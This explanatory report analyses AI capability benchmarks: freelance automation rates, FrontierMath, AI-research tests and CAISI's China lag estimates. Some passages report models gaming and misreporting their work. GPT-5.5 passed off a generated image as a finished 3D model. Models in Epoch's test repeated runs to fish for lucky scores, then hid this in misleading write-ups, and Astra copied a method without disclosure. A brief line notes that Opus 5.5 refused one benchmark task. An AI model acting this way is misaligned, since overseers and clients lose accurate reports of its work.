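A 45-point Elo gap implies a win rate of about 56%, so judges would slightly prefer the older model's work. Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each task. Elo scores rank models against one another, so they don't show how a model compares with a professional, as a win-or-tie rate does.

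### 240 freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* mostly from finished work they bought from freelancers on the job platform Upwork. Each of the 240 projects includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Only ten projects are public, which makes it less likely that a model has memorised the rest.

The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. Together the projects are worth about $144,000. The freelancers reported these times and prices themselves.

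The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, with many projects in video, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design and audio. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with a client or a team. They also left out most writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding those projects makes sense in a test of what AI can't yet do, but it lowers the scores. A result of 40% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of all freelance work.

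One project asks for a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of an emerald-cut one. The input is a photograph and a table of specifications. The client wants a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. An evaluator studies the professional's version, opens the AI's files and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
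2. It satisfies the brief as well, and the client would accept it.
3. It is also better overall.

Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority verdict counts. The automation rate is the share of projects with a majority verdict of 2 or 3. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the ring would not pass as finished work.

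These evaluators know which version is the AI's, and their training covers common AI mistakes. Both help them find faults, but may also make them stricter than GDPval's graders.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Results published | Model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
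| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is not due to chance. But Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with a rival's, and the test setup can greatly affect the results.

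Part of the earlier rise came from changes in the test conditions. In 2025, agents that operated a computer had one hour per project by default, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was allowing 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also added a second agent to criticise the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. Nobody appears to have run the 2025 models under these conditions, so the share of the rise that came from better models is unknown.

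The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* gives Fable 5's initial score as 16.1%. *AI打工大排行*, by the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (2026), explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%. Publishing this worst case was good practice, and the later figure of 15.8% falls between the two scores.

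### Whether a model can do the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so both teams built automated graders. OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 70.8% between two human experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and an expert.

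The five-point gap is more serious than it looks, because two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time. Suppose every comparison had one right answer, there were no ties, and graders made mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability q, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.708 gives a q of about 0.82. By the same reasoning, the automated grader is right about 74% of the time, so it would make a mistake in about 26% of comparisons, compared with 18% for an expert.

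OpenAI's grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when grading the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour their own output. As with AISI's graders for laboratory protocols, grading the same work several times wouldn't remove such a bias.

The Center for AI Safety's automated judge did worse. After calibration on four older models, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges can't yet reliably operate the software needed to do that.

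Human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy because agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree 0.97² + 0.03², or 94%, of the time. The researchers' checks are better evidence. They reviewed every success and looked again at 50 random projects, where they found no good work that the evaluators had wrongly failed. Reviewing every success was easy when an agent had six, but an agent that succeeds on 41.3% of projects has about 99.

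### Why the two tests disagree

The gap can't be due to different models, because GPT-5 was tested on both benchmarks. It won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

The freelance projects are longer, typically by a factor of two or more. On GDPval, longer tasks did have lower win rates. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on its projects did not fall as they got longer, and even rose slightly. Length therefore can't be the main explanation. (This also means that METR's time horizon doesn't suit this kind of work.)

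A stricter bar for success doesn't explain the gap either. Work can lose on GDPval merely because the expert's is somewhat better. When OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and thought the model's work was better in 23%. The rest, almost half, were acceptable but weaker than the expert's work. If the work had only needed to be acceptable, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 82% (39 + 61 × 0.71). The Remote Labor Index's bar is somewhere between these two, so with that bar, GPT-5 would presumably have scored above 39% on GDPval.

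Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* suggests that GDPval's detailed instructions help models, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance briefs are underspecified. Detailed instructions do help, since GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut GDPval's to 42% of their length. But Mazeika and colleagues accepted only briefs that gave enough information to finish the project. Even a complete brief for an advertisement leaves more to taste than a request for a financial forecast, so instructions probably explain some of the gap between the two benchmarks, but not most of it.

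The best explanation for the different results is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues classified GDPval's tasks as mainly research and writing. Their own Remote Labor Index projects often require 3D models, animations or edited audio, and the agents of 2025 failed at these in basic ways. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. The few successes included written reports, code for interactive charts, simple audio editing and generated images, which mostly need the skills that GDPval tests.

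The two tests may rank models differently. Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5 by over 100 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as the slightly older Opus 4.8. A company choosing a model for office documents should therefore give little weight to the Remote Labor Index, and an animation studio should give little to GDPval.

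### Clients, revisions and mistakes

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index lets the model discuss the assignment. The standard prompt for the Remote Labor Index tells agents not to ask questions. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks specific questions when the answer could change the result. This is valuable in real work, but it can't raise a model's score on these tests.

Models also get no chance to revise their work after a client's comments, while a freelancer's final version may include changes the client asked for. The comparison may therefore be unfair to the models, and some of their rejected work might need only one more round of revision. But a freelancer can usually understand feedback like "make it warmer", and no one has tested whether the models can.

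Mistakes in a test also have no real consequences. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses on GDPval as catastrophic, for example because the work insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis. That is about one in 55 of all the pieces of work it produced. A professional who made such a mistake every few months might lose their job or licence, but in the win rate it has the same weight as a loss due to a poorly formatted slide.

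Somebody also has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the effect with a simple model, in which an expert tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review GPT-5's work. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert, so it took about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 0.39. If the expert reviews every output and redoes the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

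The AI saves time only if its win rate, w, is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. The formula underestimates the AI's benefit when an expert can reuse part of a failed attempt, but overestimates it by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

The cost of failed attempts also matters for freelance work. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average human price of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per success. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, also reports a 20% price cut from the previous version. But a real client still has to identify the four projects in ten that are good, without a professional's version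 to compare them with.

### From winning on deliverables to doing the job

Even a very high GDPval score would not justify saying that AI matches professionals in 44 occupations. The 220 public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks on the US government's list for these jobs, or 14%. The test leaves out physical work, so a model that writes better patient reports than a nurse has not shown that it can do any bedside work. An occupation could qualify even if 40% of its tasks were not digital, and the classification also seems generous, since it counts registered nursing as predominantly digital.

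OpenAI is fairly open about these limits. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval an "initial cut" of knowledge work and say it excludes tasks that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also note that the instructions supply the full context, whereas at work it often takes effort to find out what needs doing. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, concluded only that people in these jobs can hand some of their work to AI and spend the time on something more valuable.

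The Remote Labor Index is closer to a job because it tests whole projects, which are what freelancers sell. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a model scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they excluded. The test also leaves out other parts of a freelancer's job, such as finding clients, agreeing on a price and dealing with complaints.

Anthropic suggests that legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks may keep people from using models for tasks the models can do. For example, researchers judged in an earlier study that language models could speed up authorising drug refills, part of a pharmacist's work, but Anthropic had not seen its Claude models used for this.

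Studies of people at work, such as AISI's February 2026 pilot on workplace productivity and METR's trials with software developers, are a better test of the step from tasks to jobs. Labour market data can help too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting, that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers, and growth in AI-related projects doesn't rule out losses elsewhere. But the findings show why automation rates are a poor forecast of employment, since they measure performance on a fixed set of past projects while clients change what they ask for.

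## Mathematics and AI research: problems with known answers and problems without

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index need people to judge each piece of work. Mathematics often doesn't, because a computer can check the answer to a well-posed problem at once. By September 2026, models had solved almost all of the hardest test of this kind. Research is harder to test because nobody knows the answer beforehand, and studies of AI models doing AI research have reached very different results.

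### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the lower tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

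In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4 describes the main constraint, which is that even a very abstract problem has to end in one exact number of roughly 20 digits or more. A computer can grade such an answer, and a model has practically no chance of guessing it. But this format leaves out a large part of mathematics. A model gets full marks if it works out a few small cases, spots a pattern and extrapolates correctly, while a journal would require a proof.

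### What forty mathematicians scored

Epoch AI held a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025 to set a human baseline for its FrontierMath benchmark, as announced in *FrontierMath competition*. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject-matter experts formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but not use AI. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark, attempted the same problems.

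Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives two human scores, and the model falls between them. It also adjusts the scores for the contest's different mix of difficulty:

| | Score in the contest | Adjusted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% | about 37% |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% | 52% |

The average team solved about 4.4 problems, o4-mini solved five, and the eight teams together solved eight. The model therefore beat the mathematicians if it is compared with the average team, but lost to them if it is compared with all the teams combined. Its lead over the average team was less than one problem, which is too small to be meaningful.

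The average is too low as a measure of expertise, because no team had an expert in all four of the specialised subjects. The combined score gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. A fairer comparison would be with the problems o4-mini could solve at least once in eight attempts.

Between them, the eight teams solved 35% of the problems, compared with about 81% if each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.81⁸). The teams therefore mostly solved the same few problems, and nobody solved the other 15. Another eight teams of the same kind would probably have added little, though specialists in the missing fields might have added more.

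Epoch AI considers 30–50% the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark, but doubts its own adjustment. The same calculation gives o4-mini about 37%, but it actually scored 19%. If the adjustment exaggerated the human scores by the same factor, the range would be about 15–27%. However, people might have done much better with more time. The model spent 5 to 20 minutes on each problem, while participants reported in a survey after the contest that they had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite one.

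### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI funded FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems in the lower tiers and can see the solutions to all but about 50, which Epoch withholds. It also has 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The agreement not to train on this material was verbal, according to Epoch's side in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

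The problems that Epoch holds back provide a check. If OpenAI had trained a model on the problems it could see, that model should do better on them than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports these scores for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems Epoch holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The difference on Tiers 1–3 is in the suspicious direction, but the difference on Tier 4 is larger and in the opposite direction. Neither is statistically significant. With only 20 held-back problems in Tier 4, the check would catch wholesale memorisation but could easily miss a modest advantage. Results from OpenAI's competitors are more reassuring. Anthropic has no access to the problems, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 in mid-2026, so a model can get a high score without access.

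### Errors in two problems out of five

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share with errors as 42%. According to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*, this included 128 of the 300 problems in the lower tiers (123 corrected and five removed) and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (12 corrected and seven removed).

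When the official answer is wrong, a model that finds the right one gets no credit, so the old scores were too low, perhaps by a lot. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system in which several AI agents work on a problem together, solved 23 of the 48 scored problems in Tier 4 that spring. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports this as a record of 48%. Epoch ran the test without showing the developers the problems, and Google set no token limit. If all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 and no correct solution to them could have scored, the system solved 23 of the 29 sound problems, or 79%. That is the most generous reading, since some of the faulty problems may have had usable answers.

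The errors also affect the human baseline. If the 23 contest problems had errors at the same rate as the rest of the lower tiers, about ten of them were faulty. Some of the 15 problems that no team solved may have been impossible to get right. Epoch does not appear to have rescored the contest.

### From 5% to 97.6%

| When | Model or system | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
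| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Revised |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Revised |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

The first and last figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs but eight different problems in total, so some of its successes depended on luck. The two mid-2026 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

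Part of the jump between May and mid-2026 came from the corrections, so the table doesn't show a smooth curve of improvement. But the errors can't explain most of the rise from 5%, and the last three rows all use the revised version. The revised tier has 43 problems, so if Epoch still leaves out the two it has made public, 97.6% means 40 out of 41. OpenAI rounds this to 98% on its launch page.

QbitAI also reports that Astra solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The test can no longer rank the best models, because a newer model could outscore Astra by at most one problem, and a slightly worse model might do so by luck.

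Saturation does support the claim that the best models can now nearly always answer a precise question whose answer is a single number, even when a specialist would need days. They can also do this across most branches of mathematics, which no individual mathematician could. Tier 4 has no human baseline comparable to the 2025 contest, but the errors in its problems provide a rough one. The problem writers chose their own problems, worked in their own fields and had no four-hour limit, and 19 of their 50 problems still contained mistakes.

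A score of 97.6% does not show that Astra is better than the right specialist at each problem, since somebody had to solve the problems to write them. The test also supplies questions that are known to have answers, whereas a research mathematician has to find a question worth asking and may spend a year on one that turns out to be hopeless.

### Proofs of open problems

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and in the same month Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This statement, open since the late 1970s, implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number defined for any square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in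 my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs have versions that a program called Lean can check.

These proofs avoid most of the weaknesses of FrontierMath. The models can't have memorised the solutions, because there were none, and there is no answer key to contain mistakes. The human baseline is also unusually strong for a famous problem, since it consists of everyone who tried and failed. (For an obscure problem it may be weak, because perhaps hardly anyone tried.)

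However, a proof doesn't show how often the models failed on other problems. Suppose a company's models attempt 500 open problems and solve five. The five proofs are as correct as if the models had attempted only those five, but the success rate is 1% rather than 100%. A company that announces the five proofs has little reason to list the other 495 attempts. Readers may also not know how much computing each proof took or how much mathematicians guided the work. The proof of VP ≠ VNP therefore shows that AI can solve a problem of that difficulty, but not how likely it is to solve the next one.

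One remedy is to fix the list of problems in advance, as Epoch AI now does with unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch publishes every solution it knows of, including those by people, and 17 of the problems now have one. All the solutions are more recent than the training data of the models Epoch has tested. This gives a success rate on real open problems, but a low rate may be hard to interpret because some of the problems could be too hard for anyone to solve.

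Mathematicians' own use of AI is also growing quickly. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using it rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures also omit failed attempts to use AI, because people rarely write papers about them.

### Comparing researchers by the experiments they choose

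Companies want AI to do research on AI itself, but that work rarely produces a proof that a program can check. Testers first dealt with this by choosing problems with a score to improve. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, had seven such problems in machine learning engineering. AI agents beat human experts when both had two hours and clearly lost when both had 32 hours. Those agents are long out of date, but later tests still give people and models the same task and the same budget.

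*TasteVal*, published by P-Zero Research in October 2026, uses this approach to test research judgement separately from programming skill. The model or person under test decides which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. A separate coding agent, which always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiment. The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

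Each attempt can use one high-end graphics processor (GPU) for up to 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The main measure compares how much of that processor time the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours / model's GPU hours

The comparison uses the final score of whichever did worse, the model or the expert. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. The expert counts as having used all 40 hours even if their last improvement came at hour 25, so the multiplier can exaggerate the lead of whichever side is ahead.

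Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. *TasteVal* compared Opus 5.5 with people indirectly, by combining two ratios, one between Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 5.0 and the other between Opus 5.0 and the best expert attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but the result hardly changed when every competitor was scored on only the other seven.

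The multiplier is a geometric mean, and results on individual tasks often differed by factors of ten or more. A model that was 20 times as efficient as the expert on two of seven tasks and equally efficient on the other five would have a multiplier of 20^(2/7), or about 2.35. "2.3 times as efficient as an expert" therefore doesn't mean that the model saves half the time on a typical task.

The rate of progress also depends on the measure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring the time taken, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. This is probably because scores rise quickly at first and then level off, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. Those hours are valuable to a company that is short of processors, but the slower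 trend is probably a better guide to whether AI will make bigger discoveries.

The models were much cheaper than the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Opus 5.5 might have done even better with a larger budget.

*TasteVal* also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts didn't produce any either, and most of their submissions combined known methods. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to invent something, or the tasks may not require it.

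All the tasks had a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the testers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried this version, so they might have done worse too. The transcripts also showed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

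### Rediscovering a training method

In Epoch AI's test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), models must carry out the whole process of invention, without a separate coder. Epoch started from a recent paper on SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave two models that had never seen the paper 3,000 GPU hours each, without internet access, and told them to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. The human result for comparison was the improvement that SDPO had achieved.

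GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that improvement on a generous count, but its method slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen (2026), the full report of the same title. Sol's small gain also seems to have come from methods it had already learned.

The write-ups gave the misleading impression that both models had succeeded. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5's notes described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

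Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5 failed to solve the task even when Epoch gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with one.

This is only one task, and the comparison favors the humans because Epoch chose SDPO for being a published success. Many researchers must have spent as much computing power on ideas that achieved nothing, and the comparison leaves out their results. A model that reached 15% may still have done as well as a typical research project, even if it didn't match a good paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so that model's 2% may partly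 reflect the restriction.

### Two papers and their original authors

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on research questions that had no existing score for judging the answers. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus money for processors, to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

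One paper received 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other received 1 ("Strong Reject"). The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, so engineering was not the reason for the low scores. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't get past.

The agents failed at interpreting the experiments and deciding what to do next. They began with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own early ones, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious within ten hours. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult kept recommending rejection and raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, and neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their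 model budget unspent.

When GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on one of the questions in OpenAI's own software, it went wrong in similar ways, so the original scaffold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That agent had the opposite budget problem, running out of money in just over two days.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on a different answer to the same question. They were also co-authors of the study, some of whose leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. The study discloses these potential biases, which matter less than they would for a borderline paper because the graders' complaints were specific. One complaint was that an agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that none could work.

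A bigger gap is the lack of a human baseline, since nobody gave another capable researcher the same question and six days to work on it. The original authors took far longer, and many good researchers might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection in that time. The study therefore shows that the agents fell well short of a conference paper, but not how they compare with a person working under the same conditions.

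Two papers are also a small sample. Even if agents produced acceptable papers half the time, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. The low scores and similar mistakes make such a high success rate unlikely, but they can't replace a larger sample.

### How the three studies fit together

| Study | Part of research it tests | Who or what judged | Number of tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
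| *TasteVal* | Choosing experiments and interpreting them | A computer, on data the researcher could not see | 8 (7 for Opus 5.5) | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts |
| Owen and Bye | Inventing a method and making it work | A computer, with people checking the claims | 1 | 15% and 2% of a published gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Taking a given question all the way to a paper | The original authors, who were not blind | 2 | Both rejected |

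These results conflict less than they appear to. *TasteVal* gives the researcher a score to improve, and each experiment shows whether the score went up. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as progress, and they judged it poorly. Epoch's test falls in between, because its models had a score but needed a new idea to raise it much.

The models were also different. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of only 0.84 on *TasteVal*, so it was probably no better than the experts at choosing experiments either. Opus 5.5 might write better papers, but nobody has published a test that gives it the same kind of open question and grader.

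None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can choose a question worth asking. Leaving this out makes the results easier to interpret. *Into the Unknown* (2026), another benchmark of open research, points out that when an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. But choosing the question is a large part of a senior researcher's job. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for the researchers' agreement with one another. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done hardly better than chance. It may also have been right in some cases where it disagreed with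 the researchers, but only the outcome of the research would show that.

A company can speed up its research long before a model can do a whole project. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies the company has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Such acceleration is compatible with the two rejected papers, because a researcher who picks the question and notices when a dataset is too small can leave the engineering to an agent and save weeks. This saves less time if the agent's reports are as misleading as those in Epoch's test, because the researcher then has to check every result.

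## How many months behind: the US government's comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI, a US government body required to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, sometimes expresses the result as a time lag behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, lagged "by about 8 months". DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

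### The nine benchmarks

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subject areas. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hard hacking puzzles | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
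| FrontierScience | Olympiad and PhD-level science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | Private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | High-school competition mathematics | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | Public | 99 | 94 | 96 |

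V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking puzzles is an estimate, because CAISI gave it only some of them.

GPQA-Diamond is the only one of the nine tests that clearly measures expert knowledge. Experts answered its questions correctly, and most non-experts got them wrong. FrontierScience has a PhD-level part, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two months later, used only the olympiad part. V4 Pro's and GPT-5.5's FrontierScience scores didn't change between the two reports, so CAISI probably left out the PhD-level problems in May too. The software and hacking tests resemble professional work, but CAISI gives no human score for any of the nine. "About 8 months behind" therefore compares V4 Pro with other models and doesn't show how it compares with experts.

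### How item response theory works

A simple average of the nine scores would treat a point on a nearly solved mathematics test like a point on a hard hacking test. CAISI instead uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The general formula is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

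Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve METR uses for time horizons. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0, and two models have abilities of −1 and 1. If a is 1, their chances of answering correctly are 27% and 73%. If a is 2, the chances are 12% and 88%, so one answer reveals much more about which model is stronger. If a is 0.3, the chances are 43% and 57%.

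CAISI sets a to 1 for every question because this version is simple and predicts results well. The drawback is that a question with a wrong answer key counts as much as a good one, even though it hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

CAISI treats a question as difficult if few models solve it, whereas METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. CAISI's method lets it compare models that took different tests without timing any experts, but the resulting scale has no connection to human skill.

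### From a score to a lag in months

Suppose a new Chinese model attempts four questions with difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and gets three right. Its estimated ability is the value of θ at which its expected score is also three:

σ(θ + 1) + σ(θ) + σ(θ − 1) + σ(θ − 2) = 3, so θ ≈ 1.9

CAISI converts abilities to an Elo-like scale, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a given task by ten. One unit of θ is 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, so this model has about 330 points.

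Now suppose American frontier models came out in months 0, 4, 8 and 12 and scored 120, 360, 500 and 740 points. The best-fitting straight line starts at 130 points and rises by 50 a month. If the Chinese model also came out in month 12, the line had by then reached 730 points. It had passed 330 in month 4, so

lag = (730 − 330)/50 = 8 months

V4 Pro's actual score was 800 points, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given question are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a question where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The gap looks smaller on whole benchmarks because many questions are so easy or so hard that both models get the same result. For example, a score of 71% corresponds to only about five times the odds of a score of 32%.

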